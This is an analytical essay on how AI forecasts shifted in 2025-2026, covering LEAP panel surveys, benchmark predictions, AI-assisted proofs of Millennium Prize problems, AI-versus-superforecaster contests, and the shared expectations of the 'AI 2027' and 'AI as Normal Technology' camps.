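In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to assign probabilities to the levels AI might reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
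|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved. In 2025, the largest group of superforecasters thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group thought it would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity.

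The 74% could include people who changed their minds substantially, because one level is a big step. A panelist who moved from a 10% to a 50% chance of level 10, with the remaining probability on level 8, would raise her expected level from 8.2 to 9.0. She would have largely changed her worldview and still count among the 74%. The averages don't show how many people changed this much either. The experts' mean rise of 0.20 could have come from all of them edging upwards, or from a quarter of them changing as much as she did and the others not at all. During a year of rapid progress, 11% moved down by more than a level, which suggests that some of the movement was just people answering differently on different days.

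### Eighteen months of forecasts

So many forecasts were too low that the evidence should have led people to expect faster AI progress. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

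Todd traced his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores grow. At the low end, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved.

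If his first explanation is right, and most of the underestimates came from not knowing whether one trend would continue, then multiplying likelihood ratios across the tests would count the same evidence about AI's speed many times. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey were mostly close.

Todd's scorecard also includes little about diffusion, where forecasters' low expectations have held up so far. A person could accept everything in it and still expect slow economic change. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panelist compared self-driving technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because capabilities build up fast but deployment is slow as companies deal with one city's rules after another.

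### A Millennium Prize Problem, years early

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help solve it, by 2040. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

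| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 (median) |
| January 2025 | 14 Metaculus users | AI does so independently by December 2033 (median) |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% by 2040, with AI's help enough (median) |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | AI does so independently by December 2035 (median) |
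| After Navier–Stokes | LEAP superforecasters | 10% for one more by the end of 2026 |

The first row comes from Todd, whose own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Both Metaculus figures are for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median moved two years later while AI was improving fast, but the question had so few users that this may reflect only three sceptical newcomers. The last row comes from Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

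The superforecasters' 10% is the most informative figure, because they gave it after AI had solved one of these problems. Most people were still unprepared after OpenAI's October release. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) calls the November proof a huge surprise despite everything that had come before it.

Forecasts about mathematics then moved a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the expected date on Metaculus for resolving the hypothesis had already moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the announcement, though he warns that many users don't update their old forecasts. Within a week of the proof, traders raised the chance that someone would resolve another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, which multiplied the odds by more than 19. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction,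 though he thinks 5% was too low and the odds for later years are still too low.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls arguing in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for political forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He dropped that argument once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. His view of AI forecasting depended partly on his view of what the models could do at the frontier of knowledge, and he had stated that link a year before. He also had more direct evidence, since by August AI systems were placing near the top of forecasting tournaments.

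How much the proofs should change a forecast of AGI is much less clear. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should extend to anything a computer can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Williams considers that possible, but also imagines a world in which AI solves the hardest mathematical problems and struggles to plan a wedding. LEAP's replies give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from one such result can be. The most confident quarter of experts put its probability above 81%, and the least confident quarter put it below 30%, so the result favours the first group's judgement over the second's by a factor of at least 0.81/0.30, or 2.7. That is useful evidence, but only about as much as two or three of the small results in the earlier example provide.

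Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis. On their own premises, this is nearly right but too strong. A startling proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, makes recursive self-improvement somewhat more likely, and they accept that self-improvement would count against their thesis. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 60% chance without self-improvement and 20% with it, and gives self-improvement a 20% chance. Her confidence in the thesis is 52%. If the proof raises her estimate for self-improvement to 30%, her confidence in the thesis falls to 48%.

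### Forecasting against trained teams

Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions about forecasting and persuasion are a fairer test of their view. They reasoned that computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in political forecasting. In their view, a well-trained team with simple software can already forecast nearly as accurately as the available data allow.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's main test of AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is sound because the prediction was about teams.

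The objection also predates the result. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to win on this test by 2028. Many superforecasters added that a win would mean little because the human baseline was old and many of the questions were about weather, sport and finance. Lakatos would not count this as patching, since they raised their doubts in advance.

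In a Metaculus contest that matches the prediction's wording more closely, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
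| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the professionals beat every individual bot. So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, read literally, still holds, because AI has matched a trained team without meaningfully outperforming it.

But both sides should expect a tie at this point. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will catch up and then level off. If they are far from it, AI will pass them, but the scores will look the same for a season or two. Scott Alexander gives the second possibility about 70% in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Evidence for the first possibility comes from a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on football games and box-office receipts.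 He replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, and that forecasters have already improved more on geopolitical questions than such figures suggest they could.

Even a clear win for AI might not settle the argument. Alexander makes three rough estimates of how good a forecaster could ever become. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, his ideal forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. He would find even a four-point gain exciting, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say it is not meaningful. Both sides would need to agree on what margin is meaningful before AI pulls ahead, if it does.

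### Persuasion and self-interest

The prediction about persuasion applies only to getting people to act against their own self-interest. It could still hold if an AI changed more minds about tax policy than a champion debater, or raised more for charity than a professional fundraiser. Changing one's mind isn't an action, and people who give to charity may be doing what they want with their money.

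A direct test would raise ethical problems, since the experimenters would have to try to get people to harm themselves. They could keep the stakes small, for example by having an AI and a trained salesperson each try to talk participants into taking the smaller of two payments. General success at persuasion would still be some evidence against the prediction, because it is hard to see why an AI that was far better at every other kind of persuasion would be no better at this kind.

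Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have replied directly to the 2026 results. Narayanan ended his July keynote with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", which fits their habit of judging people together with their tools. In October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he still argued that AI is similar enough to past technologies for them to serve as a guide.

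### What the two camps expect in common

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Later that year they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which largely explains why the events of 2026 led so few people to switch camps.

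Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games therefore fits both views, and its likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Both camps also thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at an errand like booking a flight to Paris, and that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.

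Some of the expectations both sides shared now look too cautious. They wrote that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proofs of 2026 come close to contradicting this, although Alpoge guided Claude to the right starting point and mathematics may not count as science. They also expected partial automation to speed up AI research "but not dramatically so", and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed. A shared mistake is weak evidence for either side. It counts somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because *AI 2027* had agreed to the 2029 date "only barely" and moved its own dates earlier in November.

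The statement also sets out where the two views come apart.

| Sign | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | Abilities improve dramatically faster | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
| AI stops failing at everyday errands | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| AI beats experts on programming benchmarks | For some benchmarks, important evidence that AI research is close to automation | Says little about replacing programmers |
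| Strong AGI | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, and only through gradual feedback from real use |
| Jobs at which people outperform the best AI | Few or none once strong AGI exists | Many, for at least 50 years |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the decade. That condition is clear, but by the time anyone could observe it, no one would need the forecast. The test in the first row could be settled sooner. If Anthropic or OpenAI hands nearly all its research to AI and its models then improve only at mathematics and programming, the normal-technology account becomes more plausible. It becomes less plausible if the models also get better at selling insurance and running a warehouse without years of practice in either.

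A reader of the joint statement suggested an even simpler test, which is whether an AI will need 10 examples or 10,000 to learn to handle complicated travel bookings. If 10 are enough, the slow feedback from real use that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would hardly delay AI.
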